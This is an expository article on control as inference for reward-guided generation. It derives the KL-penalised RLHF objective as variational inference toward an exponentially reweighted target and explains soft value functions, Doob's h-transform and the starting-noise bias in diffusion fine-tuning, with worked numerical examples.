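# Control as inference for reward-guided generation in language and diffusion models

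## The distribution a reward defines, and why training with a KL penalty aims at it

Control as inference treats a decision problem as a probability problem. A researcher defines a probability distribution that makes high-scoring outcomes more likely, then tries to sample from it instead of searching for the single highest-scoring action. The idea comes from optimal control, the mathematics of running a known system to minimize a chosen objective. Researchers now use it as a common framework for steering pretrained generative models of text, images or molecules towards outputs that score well on some measure.

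A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are autoregressive. The network reads the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token, a sampler draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The network learns by predicting the next token across a very large body of human text (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). In control terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The transition is deterministic because appending a given token to a given text produces only one new text.

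A diffusion model turns random noise into data through many small steps. Each step shifts the noisy state slightly in a direction that the network computes, then adds a little fresh noise. The blog post *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses one notation for language and diffusion models, in which a generation is a chain of states, or trajectory, from x_0 to x_T. For a language model, x_0 is the prompt and x_T is the finished text. For a diffusion model, x_0 is noise and x_T is the clean image or molecule. The pretrained model, or base model, is written p0. It gives the probability of each step, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole chain.

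A reward r(x_T) is a number that scores only the finished output. It might be 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one, a score from a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, or an estimate of how stable a protein is.

The last ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(q, p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)]

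Here E_q means the average over samples from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the distributions. KL(q, p) is infinite if q gives any probability to an output that p rules out, but it can be finite if q rules out an output that p allows.

### The target distribution

Take a base model p0, a reward r and a positive number β, the temperature. Together they define a new distribution over trajectories:

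p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model p0. The reward depends only on the last state of the trajectory x. The odds of x against y under p* are their odds under p0 multiplied by exp((r(x) − r(y))/β). The odds therefore stay the same when the rewards are equal, and rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, when x's reward is higher by β. The distribution p* is close to p0 when β is large and puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs when β is small.

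*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with five possible outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are valid and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0. With β = 0.455, exp(1/β) is almost exactly 9. The base model gives valid outputs half of its probability, so Z = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, and the target probabilities are 0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05 and 0.05. Valid outputs now make up 90% of samples instead of 50%, and the second output is still 2.2 times as likely as the first.

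A reward is only one way to specify the desired output. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* lists several, and each multiplies the base model's distribution by a factor that depends on the finished output.

| What the developer supplies | Factor on p0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint | 1 if the output satisfies it, 0 if not | program code with valid syntax |
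| A classifier or a measurement | the probability of the wanted label or observation, given the output | text that a moderation filter would flag; a clean image, given a blurred copy |
| A reward | exp(r/β) | texts that people prefer; molecules that chemists can synthesise |

The rows convert into one another. A classifier is equivalent to a reward of β times the log of its probability. A constraint is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity outside the allowed set. A 0-or-1 reward also becomes a constraint as β shrinks towards zero. In the toy case, the target tends to 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0, which is the base model conditioned on validity. Any algorithm that can sample from one row's target can therefore, in principle, sample from the others.

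In a language model, x_0 is the user's prompt, so it is fixed and only what follows needs reweighting. A diffusion model starts from random noise, which is part of the trajectory. Some starting points lead to better images than others, so the exact target reweights the noise as well. Drawing x_0 from the usual noise distribution can therefore introduce a bias. According to the blog post, this bias is negligible when the noising process removes all trace of the data, because x_0 is then independent of the final image.

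### An event to condition on

Calling p* a posterior implies that some event has been observed. With a constraint or a classifier, the event is that the output satisfies the constraint or has the label. A reward is only a score, so the literature uses a thought experiment to define an event.

Draw an output x from the base model. Accept it with probability exp(r(x)/β)/M, where M is the largest value that exp(r/β) can take, and otherwise throw it away and draw again. Let O be a binary variable that equals 1 when the draw is accepted; most authors call it the optimality variable. The overall chance of acceptance is Z/M, so Bayes' rule gives

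p(x given O = 1) = p0(x) · (exp(r(x)/β)/M) / (Z/M) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The constant M cancels, so the samples that survive the filter are distributed according to the posterior p*. In the toy case M is 9 and Z is 5, so five draws in nine survive. The procedure defines the target exactly, but it is impractical for hard tasks. If the base model produced a valid output once in a million tries and β were small, the procedure would need about a million draws for each sample it kept.

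Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, introduces the variable more abruptly, by setting the probability of O = 1 to exp(r), and grants that this may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". This definition fails for positive rewards, since a probability cannot exceed one. Levine fixes this by subtracting the largest reward from all of them, which has the same effect as dividing by M. One can also drop the variable and multiply by an unnormalised factor instead, which gives the same inference result.

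In some cases the acceptance event is a real event. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor exp(r) is that probability, and p* is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With β = 1/3, the factor is the cube of the probability, as if three independent judges each had to pass the text. For a helpfulness score on an arbitrary scale, the acceptance event has no such meaning and is introduced only to fit the formula.

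### Where the framing comes from

Dymetman traces the objective behind this construction to work on linearly solvable control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, who studied problems in which a controller incurs a KL penalty for departing from a system's natural behaviour. Ziebart reached related results under the name maximum entropy reinforcement learning, and Toussaint under the name stochastic optimal control. The binary variable also predates Levine's tutorial. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, attached one to every time step, with probability exp(−ηC) for a cost C. The tutorial combined these ideas in a single graphical model and connected them to deep reinforcement learning, and later work on language and diffusion models usually cites this version.

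Levine also warned that conditioning on success, which is exact inference when transitions are deterministic, distorts an agent's beliefs about the environment when the environment is random. The agent then plans as if it will be lucky and takes risks it should avoid. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and vary only the agent's choices, which makes the inference approximate. Language models avoid the problem because appending a token is deterministic, and diffusion models avoid it because the random noise comes from the sampler, so whoever runs the sampler can bias it at will. The problem is harder to avoid for agents that call outside tools. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) folds the environment's responses into the base model's transitions, so its posterior also favours trajectories in which a tool happened to return something lucky.

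### The identity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard recipe for adapting a language model to people's preferences. Developers first train a reward model on human comparisons between texts. They then fine-tune a copy of the base model to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from where it started. With q for the distribution of the fine-tuned model's outputs, the quantity to maximise is

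E_q[r] − β KL(q, p0)

On its face this is a compromise between two wishes, with β as the exchange rate. A few lines of algebra show that it is also a distance to the target. Begin with the divergence between q and p*:

KL(q, p*) = E_q[log q(x) − log p*(x)]

By the definition of the target, log p*(x) equals log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z. Substitute that, and move log Z out of the average, since it is a constant:

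KL(q, p*) = E_q[log q(x) − log p0(x)] − E_q[r]/β + log Z

The first average on the right is KL(q, p0) by definition. Multiply through by β and rearrange:

E_q[r] − β KL(q, p0) = β log Z − β KL(q, p*)

The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right, β log Z depends on the base model, the reward and the temperature but not on q, so the only way to raise the objective is to bring q closer to p*. The objective therefore has a unique maximum of β log Z at q = p*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum in the standard way, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. Unlike that derivation, the identity also ranks all other distributions by how close they are to p*.

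In the toy case with β = 0.455, four candidates compare as follows.

| Distribution q | Average reward | KL(q, p0) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The second output every time | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Valid outputs only, in their base proportions | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The target p* | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Always producing the same valid output earns a perfect reward but scores lower on the KL-penalized objective than leaving the model unchanged. The target distribution scores 0.73, which equals β log 5, as the identity requires.

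Statisticians know the right-hand side as variational inference. When a posterior is too complicated to compute, they pick a manageable family of distributions and look for the member with the smallest divergence from it. They usually do so by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Here the evidence is O = 1, and Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs) gives

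log p(O = 1) ≥ E_q[r]/β − KL(q, p0) − log M

Multiplying the right side by β gives the RLHF objective again, apart from a constant. The two sides of the inequality differ by exactly KL(q, p*). Fine-tuning a model with a KL penalty is therefore variational inference.

Dymetman stresses that the equivalence still holds when q must come from a restricted family, such as the distributions a particular network can produce. Training then aims for the member of that family closest to p* under this order of the divergence, which can be quite different from p* if the family does not contain p*.

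### What happens without the penalty

Korbak and colleagues use the identity to argue that people should think about fine-tuning differently. They start with the objective at β = 0, which is plain reward maximisation. The average reward E_q[r] weights each output's reward by its probability, so it is largest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring outputs. If a single sequence scores best, the optimal model produces it every time, which they call distribution collapse.

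Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly over every possible text, the model that maximised it would write only one text. A flawed reward makes this problem worse, and more thorough exploration would only find that text sooner. As evidence that the problem occurs in practice, Korbak and colleagues cite reports of falling fluency and diversity under reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation.

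The blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, adds an earlier experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. One mention was enough to earn the full reward, yet the model converged on a narrow range of texts that repeated the word over and over.

That example does not quite illustrate the argument, because countless sentences contain "Paris" and all of them tie for the best reward. A model that spread its probability over all of them would be just as optimal as one that repeated itself. Dymetman makes this point for all rewards that take only the values 0 and 1. Infinitely many distributions achieve a perfect average reward, and the objective is flat across them. Plain reward maximisation therefore permits collapse, and the training dynamics determine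 which of the tied solutions the model reaches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

Any positive β breaks the tie between distributions that produce only valid outputs, because those closer to the base model have a higher objective. The closest is the base model conditioned on validity, which preserves the relative frequencies of the valid outputs.

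Korbak and colleagues then offer what they call a double dissociation, in which reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, but minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning. Their example of the latter is generative distributional control, which matches a similar target using the KL divergence with its arguments reversed and obtains results comparable to RLHF. They infer that divergence minimisation explains the success of RLHF, and that "reinforcement learning" is merely a description that happens to fit.

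The first half of that inference now looks weaker than the second. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty because it is considered needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Training on automatically checked answers raises the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, so "degenerates" is too strong as a general claim. But when given many attempts at each problem, such models often solve fewer problems than before, sometimes fewer than the base model.

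How much that loss matters depends on what the model is for. One commenter under the blog post objected that a model should usually produce whatever output looks best, not a random one, and that anyone who wants ten different answers should write diversity into the reward instead of tying the model to the statistics of web text. On this view, the KL penalty mostly keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. A reply in the thread argued that nobody has a perfect reward. If human text is already roughly acceptable, the reward model needs to be reliable only on similar text, because the prior makes other text unlikely. Korbak and colleagues add that the full distribution is useful even where one answer is wanted, as in translation, because it shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that compare many samples often beat the single most likely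 output. These arguments are weak for a task such as finding the shortest path through a maze. The case for the posterior is strongest where the reward is incomplete or the use calls for variety, which a developer can't determine from the identity itself.

### Choosing the target and sampling from it

The paper's more lasting contribution is to separate two problems in adapting a model, on the Bayesian view. The modelling problem is to write down the distribution one wants, and the inference problem is to sample from it. Exponentiating a reward is one answer to the modelling problem. If a dialogue system must never swear but may otherwise talk as before, a better answer is to multiply the base model's probabilities by 1 for clean texts and 0 for the rest, then renormalise. This scales the probability of every clean text by the same factor, so the distribution over clean texts does not collapse.

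The inference problem has two broad families of solutions. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's parameters to bring its distribution close to the target. Decoding-time methods keep the parameters fixed and change how samples are drawn, most simply by discarding unacceptable outputs and trying again. Both families approximate the same distribution, though they looked unrelated before anyone noticed this. They differ in whether the extra computation happens during training or generation.

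A bad output can then come from a wrong target or from a poor approximation of it. The blog version suggests that a developer could therefore check a proposed target before training, by sampling from it with a slow decoding method and seeing whether the results are what people wanted.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies the separation to closed models. The strongest commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them by gradient-based reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues define the posterior that such training would target, with the closed model as the prior. They sample from it by running many trajectories in parallel and copying the promising ones. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation at test time it also beat baselines trained with a standard policy-gradient algorithm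 that needs full access to the parameters.

Modelling and inference are only partly separate, because the temperature β affects both. Lowering β changes the distribution the developer is asking for and also makes that distribution harder to reach from the base model.

### What the identity leaves unjustified

The identity holds for any reward, any base model p0 and any positive β, so it gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. Conversely, any distribution π that gives positive probability to the same outputs as p0 is the target when the reward is β log(π/p0). Saying that RLHF approximates a posterior therefore restates the objective in other words. Whether this posterior is worth approximating depends on the exponential form, the prior and the temperature, each of which needs its own justification.

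The exponential form has a partial justification. Dymetman shows that, among all distributions q with a given average reward, the exponentially reweighted base model has the smallest KL(q, p0). It is therefore the only choice for anyone who wants that average reward with the least change from p0, as measured by this KL divergence. The result doesn't explain why KL should be the measure, and other training methods have different targets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to outcome probabilities proportional to the rewards rather than to their exponentials.

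Although this distribution has the form of a posterior, its probabilities are not degrees of belief. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the "posterior" obtained from exponentiated rewards generally bears no close relation to the probability that an action is optimal. It uses a problem with many actions. The first pays 1, the second either always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal probability, and the rest pay slightly less than 1. Over many rounds, the best strategy is to try the second action once to learn which it pays. An agent that chose each action with the probability that it is the best would try the second action on the first round half the time. But the second action's expected reward is 0, while every other action's is 1 or nearly 1, so exponentiating expected rewards gives it the lowest probability.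 With many actions, the agent almost never tries it and so does not learn what it pays.

Someone steering a model with a fixed, computable reward is not exploring in this sense, so the practical failure need not carry over, but the point about meaning still applies. In the toy case, the target gives the second output a probability of 0.396 and the first 0.18, although both are certain to be optimal. These probabilities are shares of accepted samples, and they don't account for doubt about the reward either. An output that scores well by mistake therefore gets the same boost as one that deserves its score.

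The choice of prior matters a great deal because the reward acts on p0 by multiplication. *SAGE* (2026) describes how, in reasoning models, this sharpens solutions that the base model already favours and keeps solutions in its low-probability regions suppressed. With a 0-or-1 reward, the probability of a correct output can grow by at most a factor of one over the base model's rate of correct answers. If the base model is right 10% of the time, a correct proof that it would write once in a billion attempts can become at most ten times as likely, or one in a hundred million.

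Two papers draw opposite conclusions about collapse from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum with a KL penalty, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) examines how probability divides among whole solution strategies. It finds that a penalty of this kind leads to the same exponential distribution, and concludes that this is why the penalty fails to prevent collapse. Both are right about the mathematics, but giving every output some probability protects diversity only when β is large compared with the differences in reward. At β = 0.1, if two outputs are equally likely under the base model and one scores a point lower, that one ends up about 22,000 times less likely than the other and will almost never be sampled.

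The framing helps least with choosing the temperature, β. Dymetman's figures for 0-or-1 rewards show that a value of β means little by itself, because the same β gives different shares of valid outputs with different base models. To make 90% of outputs valid, β must be about 0.23 if the base model is valid 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is valid half the time. If the base model already reaches 90%, β must be infinite, because no reweighting is needed. Dymetman proposes fixing the share of valid outputs instead and deriving β from it, using an estimate of the base model's own rate. This works for rewards with two values, but a learned preference score has no such natural setting.

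Korbak and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their proposal as preliminary and say it currently offers limited guidance on settings such as β. They also take the reward model as given, though it is only a proxy for what people want and a fine-tuned model can learn to exploit its errors. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, the average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL(q, p0) throughout RLHF training.

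The target distribution explains part of that pattern. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, reweighting at temperature β raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence, which gives the straight line. But this calculation compares finished targets at different temperatures, whereas Bai and colleagues followed models through training, and a partly trained model may not match the target for any temperature.

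## The soft value function, which tells each step about the end

The target distribution p* assigns a probability to each complete trajectory, but language and diffusion models generate trajectories one step at a time. A language model picks its first token before there is a finished text to score, and a diffusion model takes its first step while the state is still almost pure noise. Sampling from p* step by step therefore requires, at every intermediate state, a measure of how well the trajectory is likely to end.

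The right measure is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model could continue from the current state:

h_t(x_t) = E_p0[exp(r(x_T)/β) | x_t]

The soft value function, V_t(x_t) = β log h_t(x_t), converts h_t to the same units as the reward. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call h_t the optimal twist function, because multiplying by it "twists" the base model towards the target. Probability theorists call h_t Doob's h-function.

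At the end of the trajectory, nothing is left to average over, so h_T equals exp(r/β). At earlier steps, if the reward encodes a hard constraint, for example, h_t is the probability that the base model, continuing without steering, ends with an acceptable output. For a half-written program, this might be the probability that the finished program has valid syntax.

### The exact rule for one step

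To find the target probability of an unfinished trajectory, add up the target probabilities of every complete trajectory that begins with the same states x_0 to x_t. They all share the factor p0(x_0, …, x_t), and averaging exp(r/β) over their different continuations gives h_t, so

p*(x_0, …, x_t) = p0(x_0, …, x_t) h_t(x_t) / Z

The same formula holds one step later. Dividing the later version by the earlier one cancels Z and the shared history:

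p*(x_{t+1} | x_t) = p0(x_{t+1} | x_t) · h_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) / h_t(x_t)

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the rule for language models this way. The rule multiplies each possible next token's base probability by the factor by which that token changes h. A token that doubles h becomes twice as likely, and one that leaves h unchanged stays as likely as before.

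The values of h at neighbouring steps are linked. Averaging over complete continuations is the same as averaging over the next step and then over what follows it, which gives a backward recursion:

h_t(x_t) = Σ p0(x_{t+1} | x_t) h_{t+1}(x_{t+1})

The sum runs over all possible next states, and becomes an integral when the states are continuous. In principle, one can compute the value function by starting from the known rewards at the end and working back to the beginning. Reinforcement learning researchers call this recursion the soft Bellman equation. It also guarantees that the probabilities in the step rule add up to one without further normalising.

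Multiplying the steps together recovers the whole target. Each intermediate h cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product of all the ratios is exp(r(x_T)/β) / h_0(x_0). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for language models by backward induction. There x_0 is the prompt and h_0(x_0) is its normalising constant Z, and Zhao and colleagues note that Z is different for every prompt. Sampling one token at a time from the exact rule therefore produces complete texts distributed exactly according to p*.

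The soft value V_t(x_t) is also the best value of the KL-penalised objective achievable from x_t onwards. This follows from applying the previous section's result, that the best achievable value is β log Z, to the rest of the trajectory. The soft value is never lower than the expected reward from continuing with the unsteered base model.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose a text consists of two tokens, each of which is a or b with equal probability under the base model. The reward is 1 for aa and ab, 3 for ba and −3 for bb, and β = 1.

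| First token | Expected reward | h_1 | Soft value V_1 | Base probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | e ≈ 2.72 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| b | 0 | (e³ + e⁻³)/2 ≈ 10.07 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The expected reward is higher after a than after b, but the target starts with b about 79% of the time. After b, the base model is equally likely to write the good or the bad ending, whereas the step rule picks the good one with probability 0.5 × e³/10.07, or 99.8%. This raises the average reward from b to 2.99. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.68 for changing the second token's probabilities leaves 2.31.

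Here h_0 is the average of 2.72 and 10.07, about 6.39. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives 0.106 for aa, 0.106 for ab, 0.785 for ba and 0.002 for bb. Computing p0 exp(r)/Z directly for each text, with Z = 6.39, gives the same four numbers.

Using the expected reward in place of the soft value lowers the KL-penalised objective. A sampler that weighted the first token by exp(expected reward) and then chose the second token correctly would start with *a* 73% of the time. Its objective would be 1.24, against 1.86 for the target.

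Whether the target favours b as the first token depends on the temperature β. When β is large, the soft value is close to the expected reward plus the reward's variance divided by 2β, so the bonus for risky states shrinks as β grows. Above a β of about 4.2, the target favours a. As β falls towards zero, V_t approaches the best reward reachable from the state, however unlikely the base model is to reach it. This optimism is harmless here because the sampler also controls the second token.

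Exact calculation is possible only in examples as small as this one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text has about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens, and the recursion has to cover all of them. Practical methods therefore learn h_t or estimate it from samples.

### From reweighting tokens to shifting a drift

The step rule holds for a diffusion model too, but the next state can be any point in a continuous space, so an algorithm cannot list the options and reweight each one. Very small steps make the list unnecessary. In continuous time the base model follows a stochastic differential equation,

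dx_t = b(x_t, t) dt + σ(t) dW_t

where the drift b is the systematic part of the motion, which the network supplies, dW_t is fresh random noise and σ(t) is the strength of that noise. Over a short time δ, the state moves from x to a point drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean x + bδ and variance σ²δ. The exact rule multiplies the probability of each possible next point by the value of h there and divides it by the value of h at x. Because the next point is close to x, log h is almost linear between them, with slope ∇log h. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function leaves its variance alone and moves its mean by the variance times the slope. The steered process is therefore

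dx_t = [b(x_t, t) + σ(t)² ∇log h_t(x_t)] dt + σ(t) dW_t

*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to derive gradient guidance. The argument leaves out the curvature of log h, but the resulting error vanishes as δ goes to zero. Since log h_t = V_t/β, the added drift can also be written as σ²∇V_t/β.

Suppose a particle moves purely at random, with b = 0 and constant σ, and must arrive at a point y at time T. Then h_t(x) is the probability density of moving by chance from x to y in the remaining time, a Gaussian with variance σ²(T − t). Multiplying the gradient of log h_t(x) by σ² gives an added drift of (y − x)/(T − t), which is the constant velocity that would take the particle from x to y in the remaining time.

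*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that using the gradient of the reward at the noisy state in place of the gradient of V_t is justified only at the very end, when V_T and r coincide. Earlier, r(x_t) scores the noisy image itself, whereas V_t depends on the scores of the clean images that could develop from it. Practical guidance methods often apply the reward to the denoised estimate, which is the model's prediction of the average finished output. This approximates V_t better than r(x_t) does, but it still isn't V_t.

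### The same drift as a solution to a control problem

Control theory arrives at the same formula by looking for the best way to push the process towards high rewards. Let u(x, t) be any drift that someone adds to the base model. Over a short step δ, the steered and unsteered models draw from two Gaussians with the same variance σ²δ, whose means differ by uδ. The KL divergence between them is |u|²δ/(2σ²). Adding up the steps, which Girsanov's theorem makes rigorous in continuous time, turns the KL-penalised objective into

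E[ r(x_T) − β ∫ |u(x_t, t)|² / (2σ(t)²) dt ]

The penalty is now the energy used to push the state off its natural course, and a push of a given size is penalized less when the noise is strong. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* adds that the divergence is finite only if the two processes have the same noise strength, which is why the problem allows changes only to the drift. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) writes the added drift as σu instead of u, so its penalty is |u|²/2.

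Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solve the control problem. Let V_t(x) be the best value achievable from x at time t. It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is the continuous-time version of working backwards from the end:

∂V/∂t + b·∇V + (σ²/2)∇²V + max over u of [u·∇V − β|u|²/(2σ²)] = 0

The bracket is largest at u = σ²∇V/β, which is the drift already found. Inserting that value leaves a term σ²|∇V|²/(2β), and its square makes the equation hard to solve. Writing V = β log h produces a second squared term that exactly cancels the first, and what remains is

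∂h/∂t + b·∇h + (σ²/2)∇²h = 0

The left side is the expected rate of change of h along a trajectory of the base model, so the equation requires h to stay constant on average. The average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations stays constant in this sense and has the correct value at the end, so it is the solution.

A quantity that stays constant on average in this way is a martingale. A good forecast behaves similarly, because a forecaster who expects tomorrow's estimate of a candidate's chance of winning to be higher than today's should already have raised today's. h_t already includes everything the current state reveals about the ending, so under the base model it can rise or fall at the next step, but its expected change is zero. The backward recursion for language models is the same condition in discrete steps.

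Doob's h-transform takes a random process and a positive martingale h, and multiplies each transition probability by the ratio of h after the step to h before it. Because h is a martingale, the results are proper probabilities, and reweighting two short steps agrees with reweighting one long step. Traditionally, the transform conditions a process on ending in a particular set. Here it instead weights each possible ending by exp(r/β), and setting h_T = exp(r/β) gives the process that leads to p*.

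The two kinds of model differ in what the exact rule asks of an algorithm.

| | Language model | Continuous diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible next states | One for each token in the vocabulary | Every point in the space |
| Effect of h | Multiplies each token's probability | Adds σ²∇log h to the drift |
| What the algorithm needs | h for every candidate token | The gradient of log h at the current point |
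| When the rule is exact | At every step | In the limit of small steps |
| Starting state | A given prompt | Random noise, which also needs reweighting |

Zhao and colleagues design the learned h so that a transformer can return its values for all possible next tokens at once, which reduces the compute needed to evaluate a whole vocabulary. At the last token, the true reward may come from a separate network that has to score each finished text individually, so they use a learned approximation there too. For a diffusion model, one gradient is enough, but the estimate of h must be differentiable.

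### The bias from the starting noise

The step rule describes how to continue from a state, but it does not choose the first one. For a diffusion model, the target reweights the starting noise too, and h_0 supplies the weights. Adding up the target over everything that follows x_0 gives

p*(x_0) = p0(x_0) h_0(x_0) / Z

If a sampler instead draws x_0 from ordinary noise and then follows the exact rule, its trajectories have the distribution

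p0(x) exp(r(x_T)/β) / h_0(x_0)

This has h_0(x_0) where the target has Z. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias. The rule normalises the probabilities separately for each starting point, so starting points that are more likely to lead to high reward don't get more samples.

The two-token example shows the effect if we treat the first token as the starting noise. If we draw that token from the base model and steer only the second, we get "ba" 50% of the time, although its target probability is 79%. Texts that start with "a" make up the other 50%, instead of 21%.

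In control terms, the energy cost covers only the path from x_0 onwards, so the optimisation cannot change x_0. The bias is worst for a deterministic sampler, in which σ = 0 and the starting noise determines the image. Then h_0(x_0) equals exp(r(x_T)/β), the two factors cancel, and the samples follow the base model as if there were no reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that this bias may be why KL penalties, standard for language models, have rarely been used to fine-tune diffusion models.

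Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the bias exactly for Gaussian data. If the base model outputs single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − 1)² and β = 1, then the target has mean 2/3 and variance 1/3. When the sampler starts from ordinary noise, their formulas give the following results.

| Squared correlation between x_0 and x_T | Mean of outputs | Variance of outputs |
|---|---|---|
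| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The more the starting noise determines the output, the closer the samples stay to the base model. A developer who saw only the results might conclude that β was too large.

One remedy is to reweight the starting noise. Uehara and colleagues (2024) first learn V_0, then train a second diffusion process that turns a fixed point into noise distributed in proportion to p0(x_0) exp(V_0(x_0)/β). The main model starts from this noise. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) likewise pairs an optimal drift with an optimal starting distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that reweighting only moves the work elsewhere and requires an additional model.

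V_0 is hard to learn when β is small, because averages of exp(r/β) become numerically unstable. Uehara and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the plain reward from x_0. They reason that the expected reward and the soft value differ only by a constant. This is true if the reward varies around its expected value in the same way for every starting point. It fails in the two-token example, where the reward after a never varies and the reward after b varies by 3 in either direction. As a result, the expected reward ranks the two starts in the wrong order.

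Their experiments do not show how much the learned starting distribution contributes. On a task of designing eight-letter DNA sequences that bind to a human protein, the full method reached a true binding score of 0.88. A version that left out both the KL penalty and the learned starting distribution reached 0.76.

### Removing the bias with a memoryless sampler

The second remedy is to choose a base process for which h_0 is the same at every starting point. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call a base process memoryless if the starting point x_0 and the output x_T are independent. In that case, h_0(x_0) is the plain average of exp(r/β), which is Z. The biased formula then equals the target, and it is correct to start from ordinary noise.

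Whether a model is memoryless depends on the sampler as well as the network. The same trained network can be used with a family of samplers that have different noise strengths σ(t) and matching adjustments to the drift. These samplers all produce the same distribution of states at each moment, and hence equally good images, but they differ in how strongly the end of a trajectory depends on its beginning. The end is independent of the beginning under the noisy sampler that reverses a complete noising process, but is determined by it under a deterministic sampler.

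Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, has a particularly simple version. Its intermediate states are mixtures of noise and data in the proportions 1 − t and t, with time running from 0 to 1. The memoryless schedule is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t)

The noise strength is infinite at t = 0, about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 halfway and zero at the end. The early noise erases the starting point, and the later noise is weak enough for the process to settle on an output. To prove that the starting point is erased, Dandapanthula and Boffi run the process backwards from a finished output x_1. At time t the reversed process has mean t·x_1 and variance (1 − t)², so at t = 0 it is standard noise, whatever x_1 was.

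DDPM, the original sampler for diffusion models, already follows the memoryless schedule in the limit of small steps. Flow matching and the DDIM sampler, which are more common, usually add no noise and are not memoryless. When Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model, constant noise led to a biased distribution, while the memoryless schedule led to the correct one.

They also prove that a developer needs the schedule only during fine-tuning. Afterwards the model can sample from the target p* with any noise strength, including none. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that when h_t comes from the memoryless process, a deterministic sampler reaches p* with an added drift of ½σ²∇log h_t, half what the noisy sampler requires.

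Some schedules with less noise are also memoryless. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) shows that multiplying σ² by any constant between 0 and 1 keeps x_0 and x_1 independent, because the noise is still infinite at the start. Using less noise leaves less residual noise in the final samples but slows training. However, the theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shows that only the full schedule lets one choose the sampler freely after fine-tuning.

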